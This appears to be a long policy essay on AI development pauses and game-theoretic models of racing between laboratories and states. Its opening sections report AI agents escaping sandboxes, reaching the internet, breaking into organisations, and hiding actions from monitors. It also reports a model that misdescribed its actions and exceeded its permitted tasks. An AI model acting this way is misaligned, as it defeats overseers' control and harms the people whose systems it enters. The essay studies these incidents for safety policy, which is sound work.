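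The permanent safeguards may delay development more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If all development needed this extra computing power, and progress was proportional to what remained, two years of work would take almost five months longer. That is an upper limit, because much of the work doesn't need the extra computing power, but the delay would exceed two weeks even if only a tenth of development did. By comparison, outside experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

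OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) also explains why the company thought Astra was safe to release. OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. This is an example of the policy of letting evidence set the date, since good results helped to end the delay. But OpenAI designed the tests and decided how good the results had to be, and a model that recognised the tests could have passed without being safe.

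A smaller case followed the same pattern more clearly. In July, OpenAI described how it had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, which sometimes took unwanted actions without permission. Researchers found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and trained them to remember. The company then restored access under a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. The case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault it couldn't repair.

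### Whether rivals slowed down too

Anthropic didn't immediately join OpenAI in pausing. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were taking precautions but neither was stopping.

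By the end of the month, Anthropic had announced a pause of its own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Somebody had given the models internet access by mistake, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts the pause with the company's earlier assurance. The pause may be consistent with that assurance, since Anthropic paused only some of its higher-risk training environments.

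Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some AI training in response to their own models' behaviour, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, presents Anthropic as joining OpenAI's pause. OpenAI had also restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic's announcement, so the two pauses don't show that one company will wait for the other.

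The companies may have had other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If he's right, the risk of losing employees can give a company a reason to pause. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

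Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good precedent. She argued that developers should pace themselves by taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than by delaying for a fixed period. This resembles Bostrom's policy of testing before launch, and it has the same weakness if the developer can lower the standard when time runs short.

### The second pause and the cancelled release

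OpenAI's safeguards failed again within a month of the restart. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the repairs it made before resuming training and internal use of the models on 1 October.

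The search found real problems, including a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use. It's harder to know whether eleven days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

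During this pause, OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and that the model hadn't quite met the standard.

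This is the clearest case in 2026 of an alignment result changing a launch date. The company had a more capable product nearly ready but gave up the launch after its tests found misaligned behaviour. The case also shows that good alignment results for one model may not carry over to the next. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date.

OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day news of the cancellation came out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The original plan was to release in October, so customers got a new Astra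 between two and a half and seven weeks late.

Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily slow a takeoff. During an intelligence explosion, the most important systems are those a company uses for its own research, which customers may never see. Jain said that OpenAI's standards are particularly high for models it releases to users. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one, it reduces the danger of misuse and loses some revenue, but its research can continue at almost full speed.

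### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next decision did affect the development of a new model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training, the first stage of building the model. He said no security incident or particular concern had prompted it. Anthropic moved pre-training from November to January, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

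Anthropic moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and began setting up computers that would better protect its models from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before the announcement, so its leaders now had to answer to shareholders too. There had been no incident, so this is better evidence of planning ahead than the summer's emergency measures, although the claim comes from the company itself.

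The six-week delay is shorter than the time for safety work in Greenblatt's Plan C. It also uses up less than six weeks of the lead if researchers keep improving their methods during it. For example, if half the work that determines the model's quality continues as before, the company may lose only about three weeks of progress.

The roadmap would treat all these delays as preparation rather than as the main pause. AI could not yet take over safety research, so a responsible leader would repair its security, improve its monitoring and save most of its lead for later. That is roughly what the companies did. But a company that never intended to make a long pause would also begin with short ones, so we can't tell from their behaviour in 2026 whether they will make a long pause once AI can take over safety research.

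Anthropic's other new measure deals more directly with the intelligence explosion. After training a frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help build later ones. This would slow a fast takeoff much more than a gradual one. If a generation normally takes 90 days and all work on the next one has to wait for the new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer. If AI has shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. The true effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

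Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. In the example with a 90-day cycle, a 90-day wait would double the time between generations. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands for new models, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time. OpenAI's chief scientist described a similar limit to what one company can do. In an OpenAI post, he promised that the company would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but he thought the situation required a broader intervention.

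## How rivals tie the pace of development to its safety

A developer with rivals has to consider how they will respond, because a month spent on safety may let them take the lead. Several mathematical models of this problem support different recommendations, particularly about whether rivals should be able to see each other's progress.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

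A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by taking fewer safety precautions.

In equilibrium, each team's safety level is the best response to the others'. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

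s = µ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en.

If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. As in the condition D ≤ L, a larger lead allows more safety, but here a leader that dislikes its rivals less also chooses more safety with the same lead.

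In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risks. The values in the table come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
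| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. However, full information can be safer than partial information when enmity and µ are both low.

More teams usually increase the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

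Developers can reduce the enmity between them by promising to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, an idea that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. If they pledge half, and value a donated dollar at 60% of one they keep, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625, and the risk with two fully informed teams falls from 42% to 28%. Bova and colleagues found that firms have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous. The promise could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed, so nobody would have to go first. But the winner might be powerful enough to ignore any court that tried to enforce it.

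### Three laboratories during takeoff

That model doesn't include time, so it can't show how much longer a takeoff would last if developers cooperated. Gan therefore puts three competing laboratories into the takeoff model described earlier. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses a constant share for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its existing business and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

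Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for them jointly.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
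| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06% still supports a lot of research after 69 months, because steady doubling has given the laboratories nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as they started with.

In the main version, the laboratories can't choose how much computing power to devote to safety. In a separate calculation, Gan requires each of them to devote 25%. The chance of catastrophe is then 53.6% if they still race and 4.1% under a common rule. The racing laboratories respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which offsets part of the benefit. Devoting five times as much computing power to safety therefore reduces the chance of catastrophe less than a common rule that delays the end of takeoff by only a year.

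These figures are illustrative, because they start from the same scenario as the single-developer model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. That is still a large reduction, but it is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because an AI that surpasses every human expert and is still under control can help align its successors. If those successors might escape control, 6% is only part of the risk. The common rule also ignores harm to everyone outside the industry. A government that counted the lives at stake might want a slower takeoff, but it would also have to count what customers lost by waiting for better AI.

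### Why racing laboratories go so fast

In the single-developer model, adding a month to a full-speed takeoff reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.083, or 8.3% in Gan's units. A racing laboratory compares that benefit with its own cost from a month's delay, which totals 2.75%. It loses 0.25% because later profits are worth less and 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls.

The laboratory bears this loss alone, but the others share the benefit. Its slowdown removes only a third of the hazard that a slowdown by all three would remove, so it accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and none loses ground in the contest for the prize, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify another month.

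The laboratories race because each counts only part of the hazard and each wants the prize. The table shows what happens if either or both of these reasons are removed. Each entry gives how much the hazard must fall to justify waiting another month, followed by the chance of catastrophe.

| | Each counts a third of the hazard from its own research | Each counts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps to win the prize | 8.25%, 75% | 2.75%, 33% |
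| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75%, 12% | 0.25%, 6% |

If a policy first removes the contest by breaking the link between speed and the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the policy instead starts by making each laboratory count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap.

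The order matters because the two causes multiply. When a rival counts only a third of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times the effect. The contest therefore has no single share of the danger, just as a rectangle's width has no single share of its area. Gan reports the results for both orders and their average, 65%.

The two separate effects are more useful for policy than their average. Sharing the winner's profits would weaken the competition between laboratories, and liability law might make a laboratory account for more of the danger it creates. Either policy could help a great deal even if the other cause remained.

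The importance of the prize is partly an assumption, because Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the laboratories would use more than half their computing power for research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, but anyone who accepts similar odds for one should put less weight on the prize.

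### One careful laboratory, or all of them

If only one laboratory limits its capability research, the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. When one of the three cuts this research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

Most of that improvement comes from the careful laboratory's absence. The chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had carried on exactly as before. But the rivals finish about four years earlier, and the careful laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%.

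When one developer holds back, its rivals have a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which pushes them to slow down a little. Their better odds also raise or lower the value of each extra month of speed, depending on the size of the prize. In Gan's main example, these effects cancel out when the restraint is very small, and the rivals don't change their pace. With a smaller prize, they would speed up.

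A promise by all three laboratories to go slowly wouldn't solve the problem unless somebody enforced it, because each could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. This supports the case of companies that ask for common rules but refuse to slow down alone. However, the conclusion is convenient for them, and one laboratory's restraint still reduced the risk by 18 percentage points in this example.

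The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't provide such enforcement because it is voluntary and has no penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with an internal team to make sure the controls work. They also agreed to have an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results.

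Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because it doesn't limit speed. Each company gains as much from hurrying as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work, but the calculation with 25% safety spending suggests that this reduction is limited. Making the four commitments law would make them binding but wouldn't change the incentive to hurry.

The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, so a strict auditor might delay an AI model in practice. Such a delay would depend on what the auditor found and whether the company listened, and a rival with better results could carry on.

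An enforceable rule on pace may also break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to limit their research. Even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards could raise legal concerns. Gan thinks regulators should distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the limits would be harmless.

In this model, complete openness would also slow racing laboratories to the pace a common rule would set. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take account of all the hazard its research added. Real laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The model also leaves out misuse by people who would otherwise lack the technology, so this result is a poor argument for releasing dangerous systems.

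### Stopping when a rival can see it

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms that face the same problem.

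Both firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Danger comes only from advancing the more developed of the two technologies. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some point, the hazard is high enough that a firm would stop even if its rival had just stopped at the same level and could no longer compete. Neither firm goes past this point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and stop too. They also don't both stop before a monopolist would.

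Even rational firms that observe each other perfectly can stop development too late to avoid a high risk of disaster. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a continuous rate of 40%. Better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30%, and competition for market share adds another 50% while the firms are level. The firms stop together when the hazard reaches 0.8, after 3.5 units of time. If market shares were fixed, they would stop at 0.3, after one unit. The chance of disaster before they stop is about 78% if they compete for market share, compared with 22% if shares are fixed.

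When each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other keeps going. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 10%. If time is measured in years, endless racing becomes possible when the average delay is more than 15 years. With shorter delays, firms are tempted to let their rival stop first, but if they learn of a stop quickly, their waiting advances the technology only a little.

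The problem is harder when each firm fears that the other will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race forever |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop together or race forever |
| Above 17% | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

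Better monitoring can make cooperation harder before it makes it easier. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is rational. With a two-year monitoring delay, they can agree to stop together. With a 15-month delay, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that it prefers to wait, and both race forever. Once the delay is below 10 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

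These levels of trust are low because the example is extremely dangerous: racing leads to a disaster after one year on average. Trying to stop can be worthwhile at these levels even though it will probably fail. If each firm really has a 17% chance of being rational, there is only a 3% chance that both are, and one firm that never stops is enough to cause a disaster.

### When states would choose to pause

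*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two states to pause the development of superintelligence. In the paper's model, a state that pauses makes its system completely safe but is less likely to win than if it races and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe upon winning.

Four other quantities affect the choice. Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything. C is the cost of catastrophe, compared with a value of 1 for a safe win. σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and a higher σ makes the better-placed state less certain to win. If s is a state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's, the state expects

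P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race, σ is 0.1, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If one state pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formula gives these payoffs.

| A state's choice | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
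| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state should pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. They need trust to pause together, but neither has to act against its own interests. Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" world. In their "Preemption" world, C is lower and both states race. In their "Safe Harmony" world, C is high enough that both pause, whatever each expects the other to do.

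Their formulas also give the value of C above which a state pauses under other conditions. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leading state when Δ = 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 |
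| Trailing state when Δ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

One state's lead over another can help or prevent a joint pause. If C is 2.5, two evenly matched states can agree to pause, but a state that is well behind would race while the leader paused (the fourth world, "Subversion"). If C is 5, evenly matched states still need to trust each other, but unequal states will both pause without trust, because the leader pauses whatever the other does and the trailing state then prefers to pause too. Policymakers considering a larger lead should therefore also consider how it would affect the trailing state's willingness to cooperate.

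The results depend heavily on the assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe. In the model, even if both states pause, one of them will still build a safe superintelligence. If alignment is so hard that a system remains dangerous after the pause, pausing is worth less than these figures suggest. The states also choose only once, so neither can pause and later change its mind.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that any government puts C above the necessary level. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

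A state's beliefs about its rival could matter as much as C. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans think a race has begun. In the example with payoffs, an American government that wrongly expected China to race would race too. This would give China a reason to race, and the American expectation would become correct.

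### Where the models disagree

| Model | What the competitors choose | Why hurrying is dangerous | What the model takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How many precautions to take | Precautions slow a team down | Each team's capability, and no time for later decisions |
| Gan | A constant share of computing power for capability research | Laboratories reach each level of capability with less safety knowledge | Safety spending, and an end to danger when takeoff ends |
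| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop for good | Each advance in the technology creates hazard | The speed before stopping, and an end to danger once everyone stops |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | Racing carries a fixed 15% risk | Complete safety for a state that pauses |

The advice about information conflicts partly because it concerns different kinds of information. In the oldest model, teams cut corners when they learn how capable they and their rivals are. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms need to know whether a rival has stopped. Inspectors could try to confirm that a company isn't training a more powerful model while keeping its test scores and methods private. That would keep some of the benefit of monitoring without telling rivals exactly how close they are, although *Racing to Ruin* suggests that slow or partial monitoring can still fail.

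The assumption about what happens after developers stop matters more. In Gan's model, laboratories still face danger from the systems they already have, so pausing late in takeoff can be worse than finishing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms are safe as soon as both stop, which makes stopping much more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider what would change if the danger remained after stopping. A firm would then weigh the extra profit from a further advance against only the risk that the advance adds. In their example with competition for market share, the firms would never stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would make firms race for longer, since they would have less of a future to protect. Better evidence of danger could therefore encourage firms to stop if stopping makes them safe, but to continue if they think they are already in serious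 danger.

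## How progress on alignment changes the race

In Gan's model, racing laboratories that had to spend more on safety lost part of the safety benefit by going faster. Better alignment methods could have a similar effect. A developer that can make its systems safe more cheaply can keep its pace and face less danger, or it can use the gain to go faster. Models of this choice produce opposite results, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how danger grows with capability.

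### Spending a safety gain on performance

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* imagines a case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

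The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride less carefully, though they usually keep most of the safety benefit. A developer can get higher performance by accepting more risk. If a breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, the developer can reach a higher level at the same risk, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so.

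In a simple example, a developer chooses its performance p and the risk of disaster is kp. It gains p if nothing goes wrong and loses d if there is a disaster, so it expects

(1 − kp) × p − kp × d.

Its best choice is p = (1 − kd)/(2k), which makes the risk (1 − kd)/2. Better alignment lowers k. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that nobody can yet build a system with performance above 10.

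| Risk per unit of performance, k | Developer that ignores the damage, d = 0 | Developer that fears the damage, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Performance 5, risk 50% | Performance 3, risk 30% |
| 0.05 | Performance 10, risk 50% | Performance 8, risk 40% |
| 0.025 | Performance 10, risk 25% | Performance 10, risk 25% |
| 0.0125 | Performance 10, risk 12.5% | Performance 10, risk 12.5% |

The first halving of k makes the careless developer no safer, because that developer also doubles its performance. The careful developer more than doubles its performance, so its risk goes up. In this example, making safety easier to achieve raises total risk whenever performance rises by a larger factor than k falls. Once both developers reach the limit on performance, they can't use further alignment progress to perform better, so it makes them safer.

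Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model, where small safety gains may do nothing until companies reach this "performance boundary". Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. The group considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, since it would require a safety method that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the competition. It is much more plausible that developers would lose part of the benefit.

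Risk compensation can happen without competition, though competition makes it worse. Neither the developer in the example nor Binder's developer had rivals. When a discovery halved its starting risk, Binder's developer launched about seven years sooner, with the same risk at launch.

A safety improvement can also lead a cautious state to use a technology it would otherwise have left alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a chance of moving up in every period. A state at the top level can use the technology safely. Below that level, a state can wait or use the most capable version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better.

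The draft gives figures for a race in which one state starts ahead and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The overall risks below follow from the draft's rules and figures.

| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both use it at once | 11% |
| 16% | Both use it at once | 17% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use the most capable one if they draw level | 10% |
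| 21% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |

If researchers cut the risk of the most capable version from 21% to 16%, a disaster would become about four times as likely. Even if they cut it to 5%, the same as the weaker version's, the overall risk would be slightly above 5% because the states would no longer wait.

These sudden changes come partly from having only three levels of knowledge, and they also depend on the enmity between the states. If losing is 60% as bad as a disaster, the states use their most capable versions even when the risk is higher, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues still find that lower enmity never increases the risk overall.

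They suggest that researchers who make powerful weapons safer should sometimes hold back improvements until they have a large one to share, or work on a weaker weapon so that states choose it. Applying this rule to alignment would be dangerous. Researchers can't easily tell which small results will add up to a large one, and a method they keep secret can't help a developer that was going ahead anyway.

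### Cheaper computing power and cheaper safety

A developer may become richer in computing power without learning anything new about safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this case in the model mentioned earlier, in which developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. Performance is p = B × (performance computing)^β, and the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

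s = A × (safety computing)^α × p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how well each scales. θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. It is high if making systems safer greatly reduces their performance, and it can be negative if only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

For two identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if

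θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A developer that doubles its performance computing must then quadruple its safety computing to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. If it only doubles both, an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 74%. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling both raises that 80% chance to about 83%. Whether doubling both makes a disaster more or less likely therefore depends on θ. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, although the paper suggests that a strong tradeoff is more likely.

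Better alignment research enters the model through A. Suppose θ is 1, α and β are 0.5, and each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain by winning. The table shows the chance of disaster when A starts at 10.

| Change | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| All computing power costs half as much | 16.7% |
| Only computing power for safety costs half as much | 14.2% |
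| Safety work becomes twice as productive | 11.9% |
| Safety work becomes twice as productive and developers don't change their spending | 8.9% |

Halving the price of all computing power makes no difference here because θ is exactly α/β. Doubling the productivity of safety work helps, but developers respond by cutting safety's share of their computing power from 52% to 37%, which cancels nearly two fifths of the gain. A subsidy restricted to safety work also helps, if someone can stop developers from relabelling performance work as safety work.

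Jensen and colleagues examine subsidies that lower one developer's price for all computing power and let the recipient decide how to use it. They don't examine subsidies restricted to safety. A very large subsidy can bring the risk close to zero, because the other developer can no longer compete and the recipient is free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by making the race more intense.

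Subsidizing the more careful developer isn't always safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to a developer that believes safety is much harder than its rival thinks. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy may do more harm than good, because the unsubsidized rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them in general.

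### When faster safety progress favours restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, they can restart after pausing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

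Both firms face a hazard whenever the more capable one is above the threshold, and only then. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the threshold both move at speed g and face no danger. If one is ahead, the other goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Under the racing strategy, both always go at full speed. If the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

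(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms race. If both paced instead, each would give up (1 − g) of capability per unit of time, and its profits would grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both firms would earn more by racing, even if they trusted each other completely.

Above the upper cutoff, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses the full (1 − g)α by slowing down, but it still prefers to slow down and avoid the hazard for a while. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects its rival to pace and races otherwise, much as the states did in the "Trust" world.

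The next table takes α = 2 and β = 1 from the paper's examples and sets the hazard at 0.6.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

Faster alignment research can lead racing firms to hold back, even if technology above the threshold remains just as dangerous. When safety research advances almost as fast as the firms could develop the technology, they lose little by waiting for the research.

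The pacing firms still use the whole safety gain to go faster. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they develop 60% faster. This is complete risk compensation, but it does no harm because the model assumes that development up to the threshold is perfectly safe. In Trager et al.'s models, risk rises with performance and developers willingly accept some of it, so going faster after a safety gain can cancel the benefit.

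The threshold resembles Carlsmith's limit on how powerful a system a developer can safely build, but the firms in this model always know exactly where it is, while real developers have to estimate it. If they kept pace with each other slightly above the true threshold in the example, they would face a 45% chance of disaster in each unit of time while believing they were safe. The result therefore depends on risk evaluation as well as alignment research.

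The firms also get their safety progress free, so they can't gain an advantage by spending less on safety the way developers do in Jensen's model. Every advance helps both firms equally. These assumptions suit published research better than a method that one company has to pay for and wants to keep to itself.

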